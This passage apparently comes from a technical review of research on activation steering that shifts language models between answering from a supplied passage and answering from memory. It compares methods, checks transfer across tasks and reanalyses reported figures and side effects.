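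Authority is also only one influence on whether a model answers from its context. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varied who made a claim, the source's stated record of accuracy, and whether a tool returned the claim directly or the user reported the tool's answer. Attributing the claim to a credible outside source changed answers far more often than attributing it to the user. The colour experiments don't show that all these cues act through one direction, or that a fluent passage or an instruction to ignore the context acts through it. Each task also has only twelve possible answers, and most of the transfer results come from one model.

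### Whether later steps compute with the edited value

A swap can show that a value affects the answer without showing how later layers use it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) sets a stricter test. If an edit changes a value the model computes with, the next step should use the new value, and replacing that step with a different one should change the result accordingly.

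Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations at one token without changing the token. The model then applied the next move to the edited bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits to random subspaces. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. The same edit failed in models that had not learned to write the intermediate states.

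They compared this with *function vectors*, a kind of steering vector built from the average outputs of a few influential attention heads. Each prompt contained ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, and the vector had to make the model do the task correctly. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right answer increased, relative to the increase from copying in activations from a prompt with correct answers at every remaining layer.

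| Edit at the last token | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector, tuned strength | 54% | 82% |
| Function vector, size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Another task's vector, same length as the tuned vector | 67% | −2.8% |
| Random vector, same length as the tuned vector | 18% | −32% |

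The tuned vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to natural size, they had almost no effect. The correct prompt's own activation at that layer also had almost no effect. In Qwen, a vector for another task worked at least as well as the right one, so the right vector's success is weak evidence of what it represents. In Llama, the effect was specific to the right vector, but the vector still had to be unnaturally large.

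Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, and neither task involves a choice between context and memory. But if even swapping in a complete activation from the correct prompt can fail at one layer, it is unsurprising that swapping a single component fails there on the state and country questions.

Minder and colleagues' subspace looks more natural by this measure, because their fixed settings exceed Llama's normal range by a factor of two or three instead of dozens. Steering with values at the ends of the normal range would show how much of the pair accuracy depends on exceeding it. Interchanging values along their direction between "Ignore the context" and "Only consider the context" prompts, alongside matched controls, would then measure how much of the difference between the two instructions the direction carries in the unedited model.

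## Reusing one direction on other datasets, tasks and models

A steering vector is much more useful if it also works on questions unlike the ones it came from. In the colour and material experiments, a direction learned on colours closed only 9% of the gap on material questions, while a direction learned on materials closed 57%. In October 2026, Lou and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that a single vector computed from simple factual conflicts also improved answers about retrieved documents and long conversations, and helped models follow formatting rules.

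Their vector is the average activation on questions alone minus the average on the same questions after a conflicting passage. This is the passage contrast from ContextFocus with the sign reversed, so a positive strength $\alpha$ pushes the model towards memory and a negative one towards the context. They add it only at the last token of the prompt, at one layer chosen by cosine similarity. At intermediate strengths the model often mentions both answers. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is asked when the first Ninja Turtles came out, its answer changes as $\alpha$ increases, from the passage's false date, 1999, to a reply that the first comic appeared in 1984, "not 1999", and then to 1984 alone.

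### Comparison with other controls

Lou and colleagues compared this vector with eight other methods on four instruction-tuned models. The table gives some of their NQ-Swap results. The first figure in each cell is the rate of parametric answers when steering towards memory, and the second is the rate of context answers when steering towards the context. CSKS uses small proxy models to steer, and JUICE edits attention heads.

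| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 33.7 / 49.4 | 46.5 / 36.7 | 32.8 / 52.6 | 42.2 / 45.8 |
| ContextFocus | 44.6 / 56.8 | 49.1 / 42.3 | 45.2 / 58.1 | 47.7 / 51.2 |
| Trained subspace | 53.5 / 52.3 | 50.8 / 46.1 | 58.6 / 60.7 | 52.1 / 54.6 |
| CSKS | 52.4 / 57.2 | 51.7 / 49.7 | 66.3 / 62.9 | 54.3 / 56.8 |
| JUICE | 53.4 / 54.5 | 53.3 / 48.4 | 78.4 / 66.9 | 57.1 / 58.3 |
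| SpARE | 58.7 / 52.7 | 49.2 / 54.4 | 77.3 / 68.3 | 55.4 / 55.9 |
| Lou and colleagues | 56.8 / 55.5 | 54.6 / 56.0 | 80.9 / 65.4 | 59.0 / 60.2 |

The paper bolds its own 55.5% as the best result for steering Llama towards the context, but ContextFocus and CSKS both score higher. Across NQ-Swap and MacNoise, the vector has the highest rate in nine of 16 comparisons, which is good for a method that uses one subtraction and edits one token.

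The comparison with SpARE is the most useful one for deciding whether to train sparse autoencoders. The plain vector does better in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and its average lead over all 16 is 1.8 points. In Llama and Gemma, the two families in which Zhao and colleagues developed SpARE, each method wins four comparisons and the average gap is half a point, well within sampling error. SpARE loses all eight comparisons in Qwen and Mistral. The paper doesn't describe which dictionaries it used for those two models, so the losses may come from poor dictionaries or untuned settings. These results agree with the comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which an ordinary difference of means did about as well as SpARE's features in one of two models.

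The trained subspace scores lower than the new vector in all 16 comparisons. This is weaker evidence against the subspace than it looks, because Minder and colleagues found their direction by searching the layers of a model fine-tuned on the task, and the paper doesn't explain how it reproduced those steps in Qwen3-8B.

### Stronger passages, harder questions and control passages

Lou and colleagues describe steering as effective at every strength of contextual evidence, but in Llama on NQ-Swap this holds only for steering towards memory. Steering towards memory added between 23 and 31 points as the evidence strengthened from level 1 to level 8, with the largest gain at level 8. Steering towards the context added 6 points at level 1, but only 0.6 at level 4 and 1.3 at level 8. The unsteered model already followed the passage 73.5% of the time at level 8, which still left room for a larger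 gain.

Steering towards memory also helped most on hard questions, where it raised parametric answers from 12% to 50%. The model evidently still knew many of the answers it had dropped in favour of the passage. The matching figures for steering towards the context are 56.2% for easy questions, 57.3% for medium and 74.3% for hard. These can't be consistent with the reported rate for the whole test set, 55.5%, which is lower than all three. The difficulty groups must come from a different subset or a different steering strength.

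The control passages give a better idea of what the vector contains. The irrelevant-passage vector produced more than half of the full effect towards memory on MacNoise, and between 48% and 82% of it on three other datasets. It was much weaker at steering towards the context, where it produced 65% of the full effect on MemoTrap but only 10% on ParaConflict, and reduced context answers on CounterFact from 61% to 55%. Vectors from passages that agreed with the model's memory were also weaker than the conflicting-passage vector in every test.

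This asymmetry makes sense if the vector mostly marks that a passage is present. Removing that mark may be enough to make the model give a memorised answer. But following a passage also requires a signal that the passage answers the question, which an irrelevant passage can't provide.

### Other factual conflicts

The researchers next applied the NQ-Swap vector to datasets that present conflicts differently. ParaConflict puts a false claim, such as that Conor McGregor plays basketball, in a fluent text that supports it. CounterFact gives one false statement and asks the model to complete a sentence about it. MemoTrap asks the model to give a saying an unfamiliar ending, such as completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

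Steering towards either context or memory raised the reported rate of the requested answer in all four models and on all four datasets. The gains varied widely. On ParaConflict, steering towards memory raised parametric answers from 28% to 93% in Gemma but from 2% to 27% in Qwen. Within CounterFact, directions learned from one relation, such as religion, also worked on others, such as sport.

Steering makes invalid outputs more common, and Llama's results look less secure after correcting for them. The table compares the reported transfer with a recount that treats every invalid output as a failure. The recount assumes that the percentages in the paper's appendix are shares of valid outputs.

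| Dataset | Towards memory, reported | Towards memory, recount | Towards context, reported | Towards context, recount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 16% → 84% | 84% | 81% → 91% | 75% |
| MacNoise | 46% → 60% | 52% | 27% → 34% | 30% |
| CounterFact | 36% → 39% | 35% | 60% → 61% | 58% |
| MemoTrap | 67% → 75% | 64% | 30% → 53% | 53% |

On this strict count, two of the eight gains remain large, two shrink to a few points and four become losses. The recount may be too harsh, because the paper doesn't define a valid output, but it still matters to a user who needs an answer to every question.

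The vector fails on some items at any strength. After a false statement about George V Coast, Llama kept placing it in Africa rather than Antarctica, even with $\alpha = 3$. With steering in the other direction, it wrote that the *Titanic* sank "in the Saint Petersburg in the North Atlantic Ocean", which combines the answers from context and memory.

### Retrieval, long conversations and rules

Lou and colleagues applied the NQ-Swap vector, without refitting it, to tasks that need not contain a conflict between context and memory. RGB supplies deliberately false retrieved passages and counts an answer as correct if it matches the passage. CRAG supplies web snippets that may be outdated or only partly relevant. LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval ask about earlier parts of a conversation, and IFEval and FollowBench test whether a reply obeys explicit instructions. The table shows the scores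 before and after steering.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
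| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
| FollowBench | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

Every score rises, and the gains are mostly far larger on RGB, the only benchmark built around the same conflict as NQ-Swap. On the other benchmarks, the median gain is about 2 points. That is about the standard error from sampling alone for a score near 30% on 500 questions, so few of these gains are convincing on their own. The consistency across 28 comparisons is more persuasive, as is the 17-point gain for Qwen on LoCoMo-Plus.

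Not every method that works on factual conflicts transfers to other tasks. JUICE was one of the strongest competing methods on factual conflicts, but it lowered all seven scores in both Qwen and Mistral. CK-PLUG, which adjusts token probabilities during decoding, did better. It beat the new vector on LongMemEval in Llama (46.8 against 45.4) and Qwen (44.1 against 43.8), though the paper again prints its own, lower scores in bold.

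The paper defines a positive $\alpha$ as favouring memory, but all the successful examples from these benchmarks use a positive $\alpha$. In one RGB example, it changes the model's answer for the winner of the 2013 Wimbledon men's singles from Andy Murray to Dominic Thiem, the false answer in the passage. This confirms that the edit favours the context on RGB, so the researchers presumably reversed the sign in this part of the code. In another example, the reply correctly becomes three haikus, which doesn't show which way the vector pushed. Anyone reusing the method should first check the sign on a question where the context contradicts the model's memory.

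A separate table of gains is also inconsistent with the scores. It lists Llama's improvement on IFEval as 3.0 points, but the scores differ by 1.4. Rerunning these benchmarks with both signs would settle the direction and size of the effect.

### Code that the prompt declares out of date

Programming libraries change after a model's training ends, so context and memory can naturally conflict in code generation. *That's Deprecated!* creates such conflicts from the model's own solutions to Python problems. If a solution calls `sorted`, for example, a new prompt may state that Python has removed that function or renamed it `new_sorted`. The context answer is then code that avoids `sorted`.

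Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters usually kept using the old function, although the two larger models switched more often than the smallest. To check whether the new code would run, the researchers made the removed function raise an error and repeated the tests. Code that followed the prompt passed less often when the prompt offered a replacement than when the function was removed without one. The 8B model often included both the old function and the new one.

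Steering changed only a minority of solutions. On the HumanEvalPlus problems, it moved the 8B model to the old function in 26% of cases where the model hadn't already used that function alone, and to code that followed the prompt in 10.5% of the opposite cases. A vector built from questions about capital cities and Olympic winners did about as well on code, with rates of 25% and 9%. This is evidence of transfer between very different tasks, but it rests on few conversions. The reported rates are consistent with 6 conversions out of 24 in one direction and 8 out of 87 in the other. In the two smaller models, the same kind of vector converted only about 3% of cases overall.

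The scoring could also overstate how well steering towards the context works. When a function is declared removed in the prompt, any output without that function counts as following the prompt, even if the code is broken. The steering results don't include how many of the edited programs passed their tests.

The accuracy of a classifier trained on the factual questions also depended on model size. On code, it was close to chance (50%) in most layers but reached 81% in the later layers of the 8B model. The researchers conclude that a general representation of knowledge conflict begins to emerge in larger models. Three sizes from one family are weak evidence for that, especially since the best of dozens of layers will score well partly by luck.

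### Images, other languages and longer answers

Changing only the format of a passage can change which source a model follows. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 multimodal models the same evidence either as text or as an image of that text. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image version 2.5 times as often as the text version. When a text and an image supported different false answers, reversing their order switched the favoured format in eight of the 13 models. Lee and colleagues tried to remove the inconsistency with prompting, steering and two kinds of fine-tuning, but only supervised fine-tuning had even moderate success. A steering strength tuned on text may therefore be wrong for a scanned copy of the same page.

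Image contrasts can be confounded, just like text contrasts. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) subtracts average activations on ordinary pictures, such as a yellow banana, from those on altered pictures, such as a blue one. Both sets contain pictures, so the vector does not reflect whether a picture is present, but it may reflect that the picture is odd instead of which source the model trusts. For long reasoning, *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* compares average activations at tokens where the model follows the image with those at tokens where it follows its prior knowledge. This contrast more closely tracks which source the model uses.

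The closest evidence on transfer between languages concerns figures of speech. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) estimated directions in one language and applied them in another, for instance using a German direction to produce an English metaphor. This raised the average rate of the intended figure of speech from 12.1% to 20.4%. It is therefore plausible that a direction for answering from context or from memory would also transfer. However, producing a figure of speech doesn't require the model to retrieve a competing fact, which it may do more reliably in one language than in another.

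Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested steering on longer answers in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They steered three models to mention a misleading hint in their written reasoning, and only the largest, Gemma-3 12B, responded reliably. On one benchmark, vectors built in four different ways raised how often that model mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 points, while on another a standard vector added only 6 points. Vectors built on a different dataset or type of hint generally worked about as well as vectors built on the one being tested, and the results depended far more on which one was being tested.

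### Why transfer looks strong in one study and weak in another

That finding points to a missing comparison. A small gain on a new dataset may mean that the vector has transferred badly, or that no vector steers well there. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, separate the two by dividing the imported vector's effect by the effect of a native one. If $s(v_A, B)$ is the effect on dataset $B$ of a vector from dataset $A$, then

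$$\text{relative steerability} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

By this measure, the studies do conflict. On MacNoise, the NQ-Swap vector raised the share of parametric answers in Llama by 14 points, and the vector that Lou and colleagues describe as in-domain raised it by 11, a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio for the colour direction on material questions is only 0.15. The code, conversation and rule-following tests don't give an equally clean ratio.

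The contrasts explain some of this. NQ-Swap and MacNoise prompts both put a passage before the question, so a vector that marks the presence of a passage suits both. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) contrasts two sets of prompts that both contain a claim and differ only in the claim's stated authority. The contrast therefore cancels out the claim's presence and leaves a narrower signal that may depend more on the subject.

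The type of edit matters as well, and a simple calculation shows how much. Let $u$ be the direction that the model uses on the new task and $s$ the imported one, both of length 1, with cosine similarity $c$. Suppose that two runs differ by an amount $g$ along $u$. Interchange along $s$ copies a difference of $gc$, and only a share $c$ of that lies along $u$, so

$$\text{shift along } u = \begin{cases} g\,c^2 & \text{for interchange} \\ \alpha\,c & \text{for adding } \alpha s \end{cases}$$

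When $c = 0.4$, interchange transfers a fixed 16% of the natural difference. Adding the direction can transfer all of it if $\alpha = 2.5g$. The same direction can therefore look nearly useless under interchange but work well when added with a tuned strength. Adding it this strongly also causes a large push in directions unrelated to the task.

Shih and colleagues provide some support for this. When they added directions instead of swapping values, a direction from one kind of authority cue, such as the credibility of the source, also worked on others, such as cited evidence or consensus. But those tests all used colour questions, so the change of subject could still explain the weaker transfer. The calculation is also incomplete, because it predicts equal transfer both ways, whereas the material direction worked better on colours than the colour direction did on materials. The researchers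 suggest differences in prompts, geometry and scale as explanations, and don't rule out a shared nonlinear representation. Adding the colour direction to material prompts at several strengths would directly test whether the editing method affects transfer.

The gains on conversation and rule-following need a different explanation, because the model's memory often holds no competing answer on these tasks. In one LoCoMo example, the model finds no hobby for Dave in October 2023 without steering, but names photography with it. The weights contain no competing fact about Dave. The vector probably makes the model use the prompt more in general, perhaps by strengthening attention to earlier text. This fits Lou and colleagues' description of the vector as a preference for external knowledge, but such a preference is broader than a switch between context and memory. They didn't report results for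 the irrelevant-passage vector on these tasks. If it produced the same gains, the knowledge conflict in the original prompts would be unnecessary for them.

### How much the effect varies between inputs

Steering that helps on average can still push a model away from the desired answer on some inputs. Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. For each input, they subtracted the other answer's logit (the score a model converts into a probability) from the desired answer's logit, then fitted a line to this difference against steering strength. The slope of this line is the steerability, and a negative slope means that steering backfires. On several datasets, steering backfired for almost half of the inputs.

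Some of the variation came from the answer format. Although the researchers had balanced the letters A and B when computing their vectors, models were still easier to steer when the desired answer had a particular letter, and which letter varied by dataset. Vectors also tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly, though this correlation was weak. This is inconvenient for steering a model between context and memory, since people most want to steer when the model's usual behaviour is wrong.

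Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same problem in Llama-2-7B-Chat with seven kinds of training prompt. Steering lowered the relative score of the desired answer for about a third of inputs, and for between 3% and 50% on individual datasets. A lower score doesn't necessarily change which answer the model chooses. Steering was more reliable where the two sets of activations barely overlapped along the steering direction. They argue that a single straight direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. These studies used multiple-choice questions in older models, so steering may also fail on questions about capitals, but not necessarily at the same rate.

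Steering can also work differently across models. Tan and colleagues found that the same datasets tended to be steerable in both models they tested, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But *Steering off Course* tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found large differences in how well they worked. The source vector's effect also differed between models, adding 48 points towards memory on NQ-Swap in Gemma and 8 in Qwen.

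Nguyen and colleagues use a simple score that exposes these reversals. Applied to a choice of source, it splits the average gain into answers that steering converts to the requested source, $n_{\text{conv}}$, and answers that it turns away from that source, $n_{\text{regr}}$:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{n_{\text{conv}} - n_{\text{regr}}}{n}$$

On 100 questions, a gain of 20 points could mean 20 conversions and no losses, or 45 conversions and 25 losses. In the second case, the model would have given the requested answer to those 25 questions without steering.

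## Measuring side effects and steering only when needed

A score that subtracts losses from conversions misses much of the damage steering can do. Steering can make the text less fluent, spoil answers that were already right, interfere with questions where the passage and the model's memory agree, and lower the model's general ability. It can also remove a useful warning that the passage is wrong.

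### Repetition and lost corrections

Anand and colleagues raised the strength of ContextFocus in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find the point at which it damages fluency. They checked the outputs for sequences of one to three tokens that the model immediately repeats, and counted an output as visibly degraded when its repetition score exceeded 5%.

| Steering strength | Context answers | Parametric answers | Visibly repetitive outputs |
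|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 60.3% | 17.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 57.3% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 24.3% | 5.0% | 52.9% |

The table's caption gives the dataset as NQ-Swap, but an appendix describes it as 1,000 single-hop questions from ConFiQA. The scores are almost certainly from ConFiQA, because they nearly match the paper's main results on those questions. The unsteered rate on NQ-Swap was much higher, at 55.5%. If the researchers chose strength 2 from this table, they tuned it on the same benchmark they used for their main results, which makes those results slightly optimistic.

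Accuracy falls before repetition becomes common. Between strengths 2 and 3, context answers drop by 13.5 points, while only 4.2% of outputs become visibly repetitive. Some of the other failures are truncated replies. When asked who runs Starbucks, the model answers "Brian Niccol" at strength 2 but "Brian Nic" at strength 3. Perplexity, which rose sharply when Farahani and colleagues restored recall, is a broader check on fluency. Counting outputs that contain neither the context answer nor the memorized one is even simpler. By this measure, at least 22% of outputs fail at strength 2 and at least 37% at strength 3.

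Even at strength 2, where the text stays fluent, steering changes the replies in a way that the score does not show. Llama's replies on ConFiQA shrink by half, which cuts its average decoding time from 1.91 to 1.25 seconds. The prompt does ask for a single sentence, but the part that steering removes is often a correction. When a passage calls the basketball player Kyle Korver a center, the unsteered model replies that he is actually a shooting guard, while the steered model calls him "a skilled center". The unsteered model also objects that the United Kingdom's currency is the pound, while the steered model states that the currency is the Swedish krona.

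Both steered replies are scored as successes because they give the answer in the passage. That is reasonable if the user wants a summary of the passage, but a user who wants to know about Korver loses the only sign that the document is wrong. Anand and colleagues describe such objections as frequent in unsteered replies but give no rate. A better evaluation would separate replies that follow the passage without comment, replies that follow it but mention the disagreement, and replies that reject it. Most users probably want the second kind, so a method that produced more of it would be more useful than its context-answer rate suggests.

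### Questions the model already answered correctly

Zhao and colleagues steered models on NQ-Swap towards the source the models were already using. SpARE preserved answers about as well as worked examples in the prompt did, and better than the other activation-editing methods.

In all those questions, the passage conflicts with the model's memory. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* covers the more common case, in which the passage is unaltered and agrees with the model's memory, so steering towards the context shouldn't change the answer. The table shows the accuracy on these questions, followed by the rate of context answers on FaithEval, a separate set of questions whose passages were written from scratch to support a false answer.

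| Model and dataset used to select features | No conflict: unsteered / SpARE / key path | FaithEval: unsteered / SpARE / key path |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 99.8 / 88.2 / 95.0 | 51.7 / 22.4 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 99.0 / 84.5 / 98.0 | 48.0 / 13.1 / 60.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 100 / 76.8 / 99.2 | 52.0 / 50.6 / 60.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, MacNoise | 99.3 / 82.8 / 95.2 | 51.7 / 20.0 / 61.2 |
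| Llama-3.1-8B, MacNoise | 100 / 82.0 / 96.7 | 48.0 / 11.1 / 60.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MacNoise | 99.5 / 95.3 / 95.5 | 52.0 / 60.4 / 61.4 |

When there is no conflict, SpARE loses 15 points on average and the key-path edit loses three. Choosing the wrong source can't explain these losses, so the edits must be interfering with how the model produces the answer. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that removing SpARE's selected features, without adding any, left no correct answers of either kind. On FaithEval, SpARE makes the model follow the passage less in five of the six cases, the reverse of its intended effect.

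The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SpARE. The key-path researchers chose lower strengths for their own method in some settings because the highest ones did worse on side-effect checks, but they don't describe doing the same for SpARE.

Losses of this size matter because most retrieved passages don't contradict the model. Suppose that a model wrongly ignores the passage on a share $s$ of questions, that steering fixes a share $g$ of those, and that it breaks a share $l$ of all the others. The net change in accuracy is

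$$\Delta = s\,g - (1-s)\,l$$

which is positive only if $s > l/(g+l)$. Averaged over the six combinations in the key-path tests, $g$ is about 0.55 for SpARE and 0.65 for key path identification, and $l$ is about 0.15 and 0.03. Steering every question therefore pays off with SpARE only if the model ignores more than 21% of the passages it should follow. For the key-path edit, the threshold is about 4%. With the coherent passages that Xie and colleagues wrote, the models they tested kept the memorised answer in at most 15.8% of PopQA conflicts. At a rate like that, applying SpARE to everything would make the system worse.

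### General ability

The same study tested the steered models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Editing only the last token of the prompt lowered MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points. On GSM8K, SpARE lowered scores by 3 to 10 points and the key-path edit by 1 to 5. GSM8K scores probably fell more because the model has to write out a chain of steps, where an early error carries through to the result, instead of the single letter that MMLU requires.

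When the researchers edited every token instead, SpARE's MMLU scores fell to between 23% and 30%, about the same as guessing among four options, and the models produced fragments of web addresses. The key-path edit kept scores between 60% and 67%, a loss of 1 to 9 points. So even if editing one token does little harm, editing many, as ContextFocus does, may still harm general ability. Anand and colleagues tested ContextFocus only on question answering under conflict, so their results don't show how it affects general ability.

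Steering a model for one purpose can also weaken safeguards it learned in training, so a test of side effects should include requests the model ought to refuse.

### Interference with attention

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, trace much of the damage from one kind of steering to attention. In each attention head, the current token has a query vector and every earlier token has a key vector, and the head attends most to the tokens whose keys best match the query. Luo and colleagues study methods that add a steering vector $r$ to the query. If $s_j$ and $s_m$ are the matching scores of two earlier tokens with keys $k_j$ and $k_m$, the edit changes the gap between them by

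$$\Delta(s_j - s_m) = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r^\top (k_j - k_m)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength and $d$ is the length of the vectors. Suppose that a head gives 80% of its attention to a price in the prompt and 20% to a comma. If the edit raises the comma's score by 1 relative to the price's, the price keeps only about 60%. In one of their examples, a steered model claims that a maths problem doesn't give the cost of a pizza, although the prompt states it.

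In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention, and steering often moved attention from these tokens to the rest. Preventing every such shift also removes most of the steering effect. The researchers' method, SKOP, removes only the parts of the vector that move attention from the important tokens to the unimportant ones, and only in the 20% of heads most prone to this. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary query steering towards behaviours such as seeking power cut accuracy on GSM8K from 75% to 23%. With SKOP, accuracy was 67%, and the steering kept more than 95% of its effect.

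These losses are much larger than those in the key-path study, partly because Luo and colleagues steered every layer and chose the strength that maximised the target behaviour. They also didn't test the choice between context and memory, where steering is meant to shift some attention. The most effective key-path features work by increasing attention to "London" in the passage. A version of SKOP for this task would have to allow that shift while protecting attention to the question and the document's other facts.

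Steering interferes with retrieval more in long prompts. Luo and colleagues hid a fact in filler text of up to 16,000 tokens and steered the model to put its reply in quotation marks. With ordinary query steering, the model retrieved the fact 99.5% of the time at 1,000 tokens but 73% of the time at 16,000. At 16,000 tokens, it retrieved the fact 88% of the time with SKOP and 98% of the time without steering. Steering also became less effective as the text got longer. The share of replies in quotation marks fell from 89% to 36% with ordinary steering and from 85% to 72% with SKOP.

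In a long conversation, the effects of steering could also build up from one turn to the next. If a method edits every token the model writes, the edited states stay in the model's cache and later tokens attend to them. Luo and colleagues tested long prompts rather than conversations, so their results don't measure this build-up. Researchers could test for it by steering for several turns, switching the steering off, and checking whether the answers return to normal. If they don't, recomputing the cache from the plain text before each turn would remove the leftover edits, but the model would have to process the conversation again. Editing only the last token of each prompt would also leave far fewer edited states to accumulate.

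### Why one strength can't suit every passage

Anand and colleagues list their fixed steering strength as a limitation, since a higher strength would help with some questions and do damage on others. The problem is worse when some passages are false. Suppose a model favours the context answer by 2 units of log odds when a false passage is fluent, and favours memory by 1 unit when a true passage is badly scanned. A fixed edit that adds $\beta$ to both would need $\beta > 1$ to make the model follow the true passage and $\beta < -2$ to make it reject the false one, so no single value works for both. Real edits don't shift every question equally, but nothing in their design makes the shift larger for true passages.

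*Conditional steering*, which applies the edit only to some inputs, is the obvious remedy. Zhao and colleagues suggest steering once a conflict is detected, and the classifiers they trained to detect conflicts could serve as the trigger. This would spare the many questions on which the context and the model's memory agree, where SpARE does most of its damage. It wouldn't solve the problem of the two passages above, because both contain a conflict but need opposite edits.

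A poor trigger can also fail to prevent much of the damage. Luo and colleagues tested CAST, which adds a steering vector only when the input meets a condition, and SADI, which adapts the vector to each input. Ideally, neither method would have changed the model's answers to the maths problems in GSM8K, but accuracy fell from 75% to 42% with CAST and to 59% with SADI. Adding an ordinary difference of means to the residual stream lowered accuracy much further, reducing it to 14%.

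### Learning how much each layer should contribute

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARK*, a method first released as SHIFT, replace the fixed strength with one that the model's current state determines. They build on evidence that feed-forward blocks supply much of what a model remembers. At every layer and token, SPARK multiplies the feed-forward output by a number $a$ before adding it to the residual stream:

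$$h' = h + a\,\mathrm{FFN}(h), \qquad a = 2\,\sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and each layer has its own trained vector $w$ and constant $b$. Both start at zero, so $a = 1$ and the model is initially unchanged. If, after training, $w^\top h + b$ is −1 for some input, $a$ is 0.54 and the block contributes about half as much as usual. If it is +1, $a$ is 1.46 and the block contributes more than usual.

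Nobody can label the right value of $a$ for each layer and word, so the researchers use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question and passage, and training favours the values that led to answers matching a reference answer in the required format. Penalties limit how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. The original weights stay frozen, and the added parameters amount to less than 0.01% of the model.

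On six question-answering datasets, SPARK raised the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 56.0 to 67.0 in Qwen3-1.7B but only from 75.1 to 75.9 in Qwen3-8B. Nearly all of the gain comes from varying the edit with the input. When Li and colleagues instead trained one fixed value per layer, the average on three of the datasets stayed within about 0.2 points of the unedited model's for both sizes, while the full method raised it by 9.2 points in the 1.7B model and 0.9 points in the 8B model.

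However, with a reward for format alone, Qwen3-1.7B still gained 5.3 of those 9.2 points, so more than half of the improvement could come from learning to state answers in the expected form rather than from choosing the better source. SPARK also raised scores on ConFiQA, but that test rewards following false passages, so the gain is weak evidence that SPARK can recognise a bad one.

The researchers tested this more directly by separating cases where memory was right and the passage wrong from cases where the reverse was true. On average across both, SPARK matched or beat the strongest competing method. From layer 15 of Qwen3-1.7B onwards, the activations for the two kinds of case were also further apart with SPARK than in the unedited model. SPARK reduced general ability only slightly, lowering the smaller model's MMLU score by 1.2 points, compared with 5.1 for fine-tuning all the weights.

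### Correcting states that suppress the context answer

In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) start from the observation that a model often has the context answer and then loses it. They applied the model's final output step to every layer on 500 conflicts from Natural Questions. In 282 conflicts, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but wasn't the final output, and in 128 of these it lost first place only at the last layer. They attribute the loss to feed-forward blocks that overwrite the passage's answer with a memorised one.

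CoRect looks for these blocks separately at each step of the reply. It runs the model with the full prompt and again with only the instruction, and picks a word that the full prompt makes much more likely and that the model attends to in the passage. Let $t$ be the vector that the output step uses to score this word, and $u$ the output of a feed-forward block. If $u^\top t$ is negative, the block is making the word less likely, and CoRect changes its output to

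$$u' = u - \alpha\,\frac{u^\top t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t$$

Suppose the word is "London" and a block contributes $-2t$. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes this contribution. With $\alpha = 1.5$, the contribution becomes $+1t$, so the block now promotes "London". The edit leaves blocks that don't suppress the word unchanged.

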